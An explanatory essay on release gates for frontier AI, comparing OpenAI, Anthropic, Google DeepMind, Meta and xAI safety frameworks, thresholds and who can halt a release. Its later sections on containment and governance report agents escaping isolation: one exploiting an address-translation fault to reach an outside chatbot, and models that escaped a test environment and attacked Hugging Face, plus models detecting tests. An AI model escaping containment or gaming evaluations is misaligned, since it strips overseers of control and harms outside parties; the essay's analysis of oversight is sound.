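# Release gates for AI systems: which criteria are applied, who applies them and what evidence passes

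## What is a release gate?

A release gate is a point at which an AI system must meet a stated criterion before it can be used more widely. Wider use can mean access for the company's own staff, for a few chosen customers, or for anyone who signs up. These systems are mostly *frontier* models, general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones and that power products such as chatbots and coding agents. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why such models need special oversight. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers have trouble preventing a model from causing harm once it is in broad use, and models can spread rapidly, which lets people get around the developer's protections.

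### The four parts

Every gate has a *criterion*, the property being tested, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. It has a *threshold*, the level of that property at which the decision changes. It also has a *gatekeeper*, the person or body with authority to pass or stop the system, and a *consequence of failure*, what happens to a system that does not pass.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, that includes all four. Under this policy, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Safeguards lower risk without removing the capability itself. For example, the model may refuse certain requests, software may monitor for misuse, or only vetted customers may get access. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and,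 according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership is the gatekeeper because it makes the final decision.

That arrangement has two thresholds. The first, "High", is a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it has not failed, but the company must then provide stronger protection. The second is the pass mark, which rests on the word "sufficiently" and is therefore a matter of judgement. In *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices, the UK government suggested that developers tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the line. This is a demanding standard. A score on a fixed set of hacking tasks can come close to meeting it, but "sufficiently" does not. The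 British officials also doubted that any predefined set of tests could reliably detect every identified risk.

Anderljung and colleagues described a range of consequences, from release without restriction, through release under safeguards, to no release. The consequence can also apply to development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, covers commitments to stop deploying a model and commitments to stop developing it. The difference matters because a company can keep a model from the public for months while its researchers continue to make it more capable.

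### What is not a gate

A test is a release gate only if its result could change the decision to release. Suppose a company builds a model called Tern and measures how often it can break into a practice computer network. If the company would release Tern whatever the score, the test is not a gate, though it may well be worth running because the staff learn where to put their effort.

Under a duty to publish, the company must tell the public how Tern scored, but it can still release Tern, even if the result is alarming and is published on the morning of the launch. Publication can put considerable pressure on the company's future decisions, because customers may stay away, journalists may ask questions and legislators may take an interest.

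Monitoring after release picks up things that no earlier test would have found. The British government observed that a model's abilities and limits often come to light only after millions of people have used it. Monitoring can also lead a company to restrict access or withdraw a model, but only after people have been exposed to it. If the company has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can run, it can no longer restrict access. Monitoring is part of a gate only where somebody must respond to a finding by deciding again whether use may continue or widen.

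### From testing to thresholds, 2023–2024

In the first broad set of promises by AI companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release. The White House announced the agreement on 21 July 2023, and AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves the fact sheet. Much of the testing was to be *red teaming*, in which testers act as adversaries and look for ways to misuse a system or break its defences. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models. According to the full text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, these reports were to include the results of adversarial testing of a model's "fitness for deployment".

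The companies did not say in that text what result would make a model unfit, or promise to hold such a model back. Within days, the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had named no common series of tests or benchmarks. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. For a second round of promises in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, so a firm well behind the leaders could also be covered.

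Thresholds became part of the official discussion in October 2023, when the British government published its survey ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Six of the nine processes it described matched what many leading companies had promised in July. One of the other three, "responsible capability scaling", amounts to a sequence of gates. A developer sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to particular protections at each one. Once the protections are in place, it assesses the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains. It also prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready. The government called the document a potential menu and did not require anyone to adopt the processes.

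Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, including the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company defines the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies agreed to go further with a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. By August 2024, METR had identified three companies with detailed policies of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

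The Seoul promises added a threshold and a consequence, the two things missing in July 2023, but changed little about who acts as gatekeeper. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had exceeded them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

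### One model, from plan to update

Release gates stand between the stages of a model's life, which companies divide in different ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A finer division gives six points for gates, and Tern can go through all of them.

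The first gate comes before training. Because Tern doesn't exist yet, the company runs *capability evaluations*, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, on Tern's predecessor and on small trial versions of the new design, then uses the results to estimate what Tern will be able to do. If the estimate puts Tern near the company's threshold for cyberattack, the company might begin training only after it has tightened security around the weights. The British government's reason for a gate this early was that a dangerous model can do harm without being released, if somebody steals it or it leaks.

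During training, the company can test saved copies of the model at points fixed beforehand and compare the results with the projection. Abilities may arrive sooner than expected, and a developer that tests too rarely may find its model already well past the threshold for concern. One remedy is a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers action early. If real concern begins when Tern solves 80 per cent of the hacking tasks, the company might stop and strengthen its protections at 60 per cent. If the model fails this gate, training pauses or changes course. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in 2026 while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured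 safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of that kind.

These first two points are gates only in a loose sense, because passing them does not make Tern available to anyone. The third, *internal deployment*, is a gate in the full sense. It is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, and it can expose a great deal, since an agent that writes code for the company may have access to the internet and to company systems. How well Tern can attack a network is still a criterion here. The company also considers whether Tern does what its users intend and whether the company's monitors would detect it if it did not. OpenAI tests for both before employees use a model outside the research environment, according to EconoTimes.

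Internal use also produces evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A cautious developer therefore gives a small group access first and treats the results as part of the evidence for deciding whether to give a larger group access.

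The fourth point comes before release to selected partners. Suppose that Tern has crossed the cyberattack threshold and the company wants to offer it to a dozen security firms for finding and repairing flaws. Because Tern's ability is already established, testing now focuses on the safeguards. Red teamers try to get past Tern's refusals, and outside evaluators look for what the company's own people missed. The British government advised giving such evaluators enough time, as well as a version of the model without its safety mitigations, because users may find a way around those mitigations. The risk that remains after this work is the residual risk. The gatekeeper may reasonably accept more of it than for a public release, because the twelve customers are known and under contract, and the company can end their access in an afternoon.

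General release, the fifth point, changes that calculation even if Tern stays the same. A trick that works once in a hundred thousand attempts may never turn up among twelve firms but will turn up daily among tens of millions of users. *Staged release* means opening access in steps, from staff to partners to the public, so that the developer can notice harm while it is still small and the step can be reversed. Publishing the weights cannot be reversed, and users can strip out the safeguards, so a gatekeeper who allows it has to judge Tern more or less as though it had none. At launch, the company publishes a *system card*, which reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can use it to check the gatekeeper's reasoning, but usually only after the decision has taken effect.

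The last point recurs for as long as Tern is in use. If the company trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it act on the internet, the old results may no longer describe the system people are using. The British government recommended a new risk assessment after such changes, as well as regular evaluations. If Tern fails at this stage, the company may have to withhold the update. It may also have to restrict something customers already depend on, so the government advised companies to warn them in advance that their access might be reduced. Somebody also has to define which updates are large enough to trigger another gate. If the company sets that threshold too high, Tern can change a lot through small updates without ever triggering one.

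### The questions behind any sequence

Across these six points, the evidence improves but stopping becomes more disruptive. Before training, the company has only a projection, and would lose little except time by stopping. It knows far more about Tern after general release, but a halt then disrupts every customer. Choosing where to put the gates is therefore only part of the design, and four other questions need separate answers.

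Release gates differ in what they test and who decides. The criteria determine which harms can stop a release. If a company's gates cover only weapons and cyberattacks, even strong evidence that a model worsens its users' mental health can't affect the decision. A safety committee, a chief executive with a launch date, and a government agency that will be blamed if something goes wrong may also reach different decisions from the same results.

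A release gate also needs a standard for what evidence is enough. When a red team works on Tern for two weeks and finds no way past its safeguards, the safeguards may be strong, or two weeks may have been too short. Someone has to decide in advance how to interpret that result, and whether the company has to show that Tern is safe or its critics have to show that it is not. Someone also has to choose the order of the tests. A quick automated evaluation can save the experts time by catching obvious failures first, but if they see only what it flags, a model they would have stopped can pass.

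People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the next. For example, two gatekeepers may accept the same criterion, threshold and score for Tern but disagree about whether two weeks of red teaming was enough.

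## Which criteria do AI companies apply before release?

The large AI companies set out their release criteria in safety frameworks, which they write, revise and interpret themselves. There are four kinds of criteria. A *capability* criterion concerns what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A *safeguard* criterion concerns how well refusals, monitoring and restricted access prevent people from misusing what the model can do. An *alignment* criterion concerns whether the model does what its developer and users intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. A *security* criterion concerns whether thieves could steal the weights or the model could escape the environment the company runs it in.

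Companies usually assess a model's capability first, and the result determines how much evidence they must provide on the other criteria. As long as Tern can barely break into a practice network, its developer needs little protection against hackers using it.

### Where the capability thresholds lie

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself). An area qualifies only if the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm and can be measured. The harm must also have been unachievable with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so many serious harms fall outside the framework.

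Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* when it significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* when it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

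In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, with suitable tools but no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in use. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw still unknown to the software's makers. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

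OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement use the company's own research in 2024 as the baseline. A model is rated High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. If the High rating is in cybersecurity, it must also guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model rated Critical, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had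 done so.

OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it had such a model. But on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. In late September it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. For now, its standards for Critical models are spread across posts about particular models and practices, so outsiders can read what OpenAI did but have no general standard, published beforehand, to judge it against.

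Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets different thresholds. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

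Anthropic's third threshold concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act covertly well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. An unchanged model could therefore cross this threshold if a company gave it more access.

A model crosses the last threshold, automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that pointed to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold remains uncrossed if AI tools speed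 up research a great deal but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is far lower, since it requires only a good assistant for each researcher.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed use.

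In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta first describes catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then assesses how far a model would help someone bring them about. This framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing risk areas. Elon Musk's company xAI relied more on numerical thresholds in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. A model was to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests and to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

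### Manipulation and the legal framework

The clearest disagreement over which harms belong in a framework concerns manipulation. The first version of the Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that the problem needs society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. It kept its ban on political manipulation, and it studies effects on users' emotional wellbeing outside the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, arguing that the old Critical threshold had been the power to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interest, and that the need for a response from society does not relieve the developer of its own share of the responsibility.

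OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its severity threshold is a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

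The new document makes only limited changes to the capability criteria. For cyberattack and biology, the upper two of its three tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical. Manipulation is again a recognised risk but has no tiers, because OpenAI considers monitoring after deployment a better remedy than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore still does not commit to holding a model back at any level of manipulation risk.

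The document is more useful on residual risk. If OpenAI judges the risk acceptable, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, so uncertainty leads to more protection. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

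### Safeguards, alignment and security

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to make a case for its protections. OpenAI does this in a Safeguards Report. Staff identify each way the deployment could lead to severe harm, match it with safeguards, and give evidence of how well these work and how much risk remains. For malicious users, OpenAI accepts three arguments: that they cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only people the company has reason to trust have access. Possible evidence includes how much effort red teamers needed to break through and how quickly engineers patched a known *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's refusals.

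OpenAI's gate for misalignment allows five possible arguments that a model will not cause harm on its own initiative. The model may be incapable of acting alone, it may have sound values, or it may reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. Human and automated overseers may also be able to stop it in time, or it may lack the permissions and connections it would need to cause the harm. The last two arguments can hold even if the model is badly misaligned, so a model can pass the gate without anyone having shown that it is aligned.

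This flexibility matters because alignment is hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Each has weaknesses. For example, a model may detect that it is taking a fixed test, and a good score may then not carry over to ordinary use.

At its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as a package it calls ASL-3. The package includes *classifiers* (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. For misaligned systems, Anthropic promises to disclose its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

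The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it thinks necessary is widest on security. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, which would mean resisting very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself commits to funding and completing ambitious security research projects at that threshold, but completing them may not bring its security to level 4.

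### OpenAI's three stages

How much each kind of criterion counts depends on the model's stage. OpenAI's scheme of 18 November 2026 makes this explicit for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the scheme in detail. OpenAI combines four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with human follow-up. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in.

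At the research stage, the main criterion is containment, because OpenAI does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can touch, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models look for a way out. It also monitors everything that frontier models generate at this stage, and a model that reaches the internet triggers an automatic halt and a call to security staff. The monitoring announced in August requires about 20 per cent extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

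OpenAI guards a model most closely while the public cannot use it. Its reasons are that the model has not finished its safety training, that it takes huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one, and that researchers sometimes run it on a scale no customer would. In one case, they had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October while it traced the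 cause and added two independent blocks.

The second stage begins when employees use the model for ordinary work outside isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. The main criteria become alignment and *monitorability*, which is how easily a monitor can tell what a model is doing. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without saying so. Some tests look for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also applies the same cyberattack and biological misuse classifiers that it uses for the public, and it monitors especially for data leaving the company.

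External deployment gives access to users who want the model to do harm, so robustness against misuse also becomes a main criterion. OpenAI runs a wider set of alignment and safety evaluations, attacks its most advanced models with automated tools, and adds outside testing for the most capable ones. It also reviews alerts from internal use to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, it can investigate patterns across several accounts that no single conversation would reveal. It reserves some abilities for vetted specialists, through one programme for cyberdefence and another for the life sciences.

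OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short at any stage, but it is harder to tell how far short it must fall. For example, 日本時事新聞 names the tests that precede internal deployment but gives no failure rate that would keep a model in isolation.

### The frameworks side by side

Anthropic has no comparable sequence of stages. It publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, regardless of release dates, covering all its public models and some internal ones. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it provides a separate analysis with the release. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that the model may pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Staff may have been working with the model for some time by then. The Risk Report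 must include careful reasoning about whether the benefits justify the risks, but for internal deployment this requires Anthropic to explain its decision more than it controls whether the model can be used.

| Company and version | Risk areas | Thresholds | Criteria for internal deployment | When a model meets a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and stages of November 2026 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each area | Alignment and monitorability tests; at High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | High: no deployment until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
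| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Two for weapons, one for each other area | No fixed pass mark; published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Planned protections apply, and Anthropic explains whether benefits justify the risk; it promises delay only in certain competitive situations |
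| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case review before large-scale use, at advanced levels of machine-learning research | Safety case review before external launch |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical, by contribution to a catastrophic scenario | At High, access for a core research team only | High: no release until mitigations lower the risk. Critical: development stops |

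The same label can mean different things at different companies. Meta rates a model "Critical" if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta could not mitigate, and Meta then stops developing it. OpenAI may still release a model it rates "Critical" if the safeguards are good enough. METR also cautions that each company's policy takes a distinct approach, despite the common elements.

### Where the wording leaves room for judgement

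OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is similar to Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Neither phrase specifies how much risk is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the 2025 version as better organised than its predecessor, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection about safeguards seems right, because OpenAI lists many kinds of evidence that could support release but presents the list as illustrative and does not say how strong the evidence has to be.

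Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also requires judgement. OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests, and a model that reaches them may have crossed a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, it tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound. Its advisers can then request deeper study by experts, and they base their decision on all the evidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

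Companies have decent reasons to word their criteria loosely. A framework that names today's best test will be out of date within months. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests named in advance, but the company dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests can miss new risks or stop a model that is still well short of being dangerous. It has since also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need.

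The drawback of a vague rule is that nobody can tell when a company has broken it. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted to finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It could identify the lapse because the policy set a specific deadline, whereas a requirement for a "strong argument" gives no clear way to show that an argument was slightly too weak. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly so that staff would not have to rush.

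Even an exact numerical threshold can be far too lenient or based on the wrong measure. xAI's limit on lying was precise and easy to check, but a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would have met it.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for competitors being less careful. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

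Anthropic made a larger change. Under its original policy, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists, one of what it will do regardless of others and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to the second list if it has to act alone.

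Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends on its competitors and applies to "highly capable" models, those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a rival adopts a much better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. It can also pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

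One argument for such clauses is that a company achieves less by pausing alone. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that hacks as well as Tern, attackers can use that model instead. Strict limits on Tern then prevent fewer attacks but still hinder people who want to find and repair flaws. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. A company may also quietly reinterpret an absolute promise once keeping it becomes very expensive. If the exception is stated openly, people at least know what to expect.

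One objection is that the company that benefits from the exception also judges whether it applies. Competitive pressure is also strongest when rivals are moving fast, which is when a gate is most likely to delay something dangerous. And each company's contribution to the risk can look small beside everyone else's. If five developers together create a risk, and each reasons that the other four would create nearly as much of it anyway, none of them stops.

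OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival offers only limited protection, because OpenAI can weaken its safeguards as long as they remain stronger than the rival's. If the rival blocks half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99 per cent to blocking 60 per cent and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

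The two policies also differ in what happens when the facts are unclear, as they usually will be, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI's ordinary rule stays in force unless the exception is confirmed, while Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply without evidence about competitors. Anthropic partly makes up for this with disclosure. If industry-wide risk is high and it relies on a comparison with rivals to go ahead, it must publish its analysis of the competition and the benefits of continuing, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

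OpenAI's version of the clause is the safer one if a rival's conduct can lower OpenAI's requirements in no other way, but there may be another way. When OpenAI's advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case, one factor they weigh is the baseline risk from other companies' models, and they don't need rigorous confirmation or a public announcement to do so.

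## Who inside and outside a company can stop a release?

At OpenAI, either the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates) or a committee of the board can stop a release. Everyone else who examines a model before launch, including the outside testers named in launch announcements, can only advise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the decision differently but also keep it inside the company.

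### How a decision moves through OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, staff first run automated tests on the model and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior people from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, uses the Safeguards Report to judge the protections. The staff who write these reports cannot block a release, but they have a lot of influence because the group relies on what they include. The group may seek a second opinion from outside experts but does not have to.

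The group's power is also advisory. OpenAI leaves every final decision to the chief executive or the designated person, who also accepts any residual risk. That person can decide without the group taking part, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who recommended delay too often.

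The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from leadership, reverse a decision and order a different course. Since October 2025, this power to block has rested both on OpenAI's own policy and on some of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the corporation and can require protections up to and including a halt to a release. Under the concessions, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, not stockholders' financial interests.

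The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. Little is known about which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

It is less clear that the committee could catch a problem that leadership had missed or played down. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff assigned to help them oversee the corporation. The committee can overrule the chief executive, but it probably depends on the chief executive's staff for the information it would need to decide when to do so. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's, although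 OpenAI had agreed to name a second within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had also not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, which determines how many decisions fall under the committee's authority.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They first had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members. Under the July 2026 policy, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report when Anthropic cites its rivals to justify going ahead despite high industry-wide risk. This gives them something close to a veto, but only in that case.

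At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level can launch only after an internal governance body accepts its safety case. On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because Google's reviewers can refuse a launch, while OpenAI's can only make recommendations. But Google does not assign the decision to a particular officer, so outsiders cannot easily tell who would be responsible for refusing.

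### The developer as judge

In all three companies, the same organisation writes the criterion, runs the test and decides what the result means. This can affect the outcome even if nobody cheats. Suppose Tern solves 57 per cent of its hacking tasks, and its developer must strengthen its protections at 60. The testers could give Tern better tools and another week, in which case it might reach 63, or they could write up the result they have. Further testing can delay the launch, so the company has a short-term incentive to accept the first result.

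In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, some of those models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails seen by the newspaper showed that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Siddiqui (2026) also mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. These accounts suggest pressure for speed, but they do not show that an executive overrode a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

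The *Financial Times* and OpenAI also disagreed about whether the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) recounts that the company called the change streamlining. A spokesperson then denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The two accounts differ mainly over whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to a narrower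 job on self-improving AI.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judged whether a model had reached a critical threshold and leadership made the final decision. The reorganisation therefore removed no formal veto, although TNW argues that a named team used to be responsible for that judgement. The change may still have affected the evidence. Specialists who sit with the engineers may understand a model better and notice problems sooner, which TNW accepts as a reason for the change, but they may also find it harder to tell close colleagues that a launch should wait. Unless Jain's office combines the specialists' findings, nobody sees the overall risk of a model that is moderately worrying in three areas at once.

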